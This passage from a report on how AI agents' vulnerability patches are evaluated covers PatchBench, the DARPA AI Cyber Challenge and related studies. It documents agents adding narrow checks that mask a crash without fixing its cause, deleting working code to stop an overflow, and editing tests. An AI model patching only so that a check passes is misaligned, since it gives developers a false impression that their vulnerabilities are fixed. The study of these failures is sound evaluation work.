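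A correct patch can also fail the developers' tests because the agent edited a test file. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the vulnerability properly and then improved an existing test. When the evaluation software tried to add the developers' test to the same file, it recorded a failure because the file had changed. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

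### PatchBench

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can stop a crash but leave a silent error. The example comes from mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. Its compiler normally passes a function's arguments one by one, but must pack them into an array if there are 15 or more. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the code that runs the compiled program treated them as packed and read an ordinary value as if it were an array.

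The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurs that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, but similar assignments that go through other routines still crash. If the first argument really is an array, the check succeeds and the interpreter treats that array's contents as the whole argument list, so the program continues with the wrong arguments.

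The agent had patched a function on the *crash stack*, the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed. This is common. On SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark that checks only the PoC, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks. The developers had fixed 92 of these bugs outside the functions on the crash stack, but in 64% of those cases Codex changed a function on the stack.

Every bug in PatchBench has a cause outside the crash stack, so failure rates on it should be higher than on ordinary vulnerabilities. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model couldn't reproduce a memorised fix. They also checked every reference fix by hand, because developers make mistakes too. *SoK* (2025) cites an earlier study that found about 12% of security patches were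 defective: 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduced a new one.

The benchmark runs each patch on two sets of fuzzer-generated inputs. Inputs in the first set crash the unpatched program but not the program with the reference fix. Inputs in the second set crash neither, and on these the patched program must produce the same output as the program with the reference fix, without any new memory errors. The patch must also pass the project's unit tests. The table gives the averages for 11 agents.

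| Requirement | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Stops the original PoC | 83.1% |
| Also stops the related crashing inputs | 65.9% |
| Also behaves correctly on harmless inputs and unit tests | 45.3% |

Checking only the PoC therefore makes the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they are. It also distorts their ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth by PoCs stopped (96.2%) but eighth by tasks solved (42.3%). The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 59.2% of the tasks.

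Shen and colleagues also looked at why patches failed after stopping the PoC. The most common reason was a local check that was too narrow, such as a bounds check or early return near the crash. Such a check hides the reported crash, but other inputs can still trigger the same fault. This accounts for 41 of 81 failures by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 47 of 87 by Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and 39 of 72 by OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, or between 20% and 23% of all the patches from each agent that stopped the PoC.

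Other patches stop every known crash but damage the program. The repair system Buttercup prevented a buffer overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. In the 3D library assimp, Claude Code rewrote a loop so that it no longer overflowed, but the resulting 3D models had a different number of faces.

Comparing outputs catches many of these patches. Without that comparison, the average share of solved tasks would be 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found no false alarms. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed, in ways that the generated inputs didn't reveal.

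### Fuzzing after the patch

The number of crashing inputs a fuzzer finds depends heavily on where it searches. PatchBench runs two kinds of fuzzer for ten minutes each. A directed fuzzer follows the PoC's path through the program and then branches off, while an ordinary one tries to reach as much code as possible. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the ordinary one.

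Shen and colleagues use this point against AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark with 136 tasks that relies on ordinary fuzzing. AutoPatchBench also does a form of white-box differential testing, which compares a program's internal values as well as its output. It compares the state of individual functions under the patch with their state under the reference fix. Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can have different internal states.

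A check that compared `claims` after the function returned would flag login-token patch K as different from patch C, although both are correct. Both return `True` for an unexpired token whose expiry time is a string, but K replaces the string in `claims` with the converted time, while C leaves it unchanged. Comparing only the program's final output avoids this false alarm.

For a new bug, which has no reference fix, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one on harmless inputs. This would catch the deleted block in nDPI if an input used it, but probably not the silent error in mruby. When the first argument is a real array, the unpatched interpreter also wrongly treats the array's contents as the argument list, so both versions would give the same wrong result.

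### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most written for the contest.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later gave the same 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. MultiRetrieval is a small search-and-patch agent taken from the winning system and run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two experts reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

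Some of these are masking patches. For vulnerabilities that made a program loop forever, agents often added a fixed iteration limit without fixing the cause. Other patches removed the crash but changed what the program does, such as one that produced wrong colours at the edges of images. Another introduced a memory leak. Zhang and colleagues don't count the patches by cause, so the 38% and 46% include all wrong patches, not just masking ones.

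The finalists' results varied widely. The table also shows how many crashing inputs each system tried before submitting a patch, and whether it fuzzed the patched program.

| System | Patches counted | Correct | Crashing inputs tried | Fuzzing after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 (84%) | All it had | None |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 (79%) | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 (32%) | All it had | None |
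| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 (23%) | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, for patches made without a PoC |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 (100%) | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 5 minutes |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 (75%) | All it had | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 | None |

Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems used several crashing inputs, fuzzing after the patch, or reflection, in which a model analyses its failed attempts before trying again. This is plausible, because each technique can expose a patch that blocks only one input. But RoboDuck also used several crashing inputs and reflection, and only a third of its patches were correct. Most of the errors by RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain came in bursts on one or two challenges, which may be due more to how they submitted patches than to how they checked them. Nobody has run the systems with one technique removed at a time, so we can't tell from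 the contest how much each one helps.

The finalists' accuracy is also hard to compare with that of the two simpler agents. The contest tested each finalist's patches against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, while experts read the simpler agents' patches. A patch that changed image colours could pass the contest's tests but fail expert review. When Shen and colleagues later ran Atlantis on PatchBench, with newer models, it stopped 92.0% of the PoCs but solved only 48.4% of the tasks. PatchBench has harder bugs and stricter checks than the contest, so its results don't contradict the contest's.

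Artiphishell's perfect score is based on only 11 patches. A system whose patches each had an 80% chance of being correct would still get all 11 right about 9% of the time. Artiphishell also filtered its patches strictly before submitting them, and Zhang and colleagues think this filtering and the particular challenges it patched explain much of the result. We don't know how many correct patches the filter rejected. Atlantis submitted six wrong patches but almost three times as many correct ones as Artiphishell.

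*P2Patch* (2026) tests more directly whether new attacks improve a patch. After accepting a patch, the system searches for another way to exploit the same vulnerability. If it finds one, it adds that attack to the requirements and repairs the program again. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java, it got past a patch that had already been accepted. With the extra rounds, the final patches also did better on separate security checks that were not used during repair. On one of the two measures, coverage was 0.847, compared with 0.781 for a single repair from the same starting evidence.
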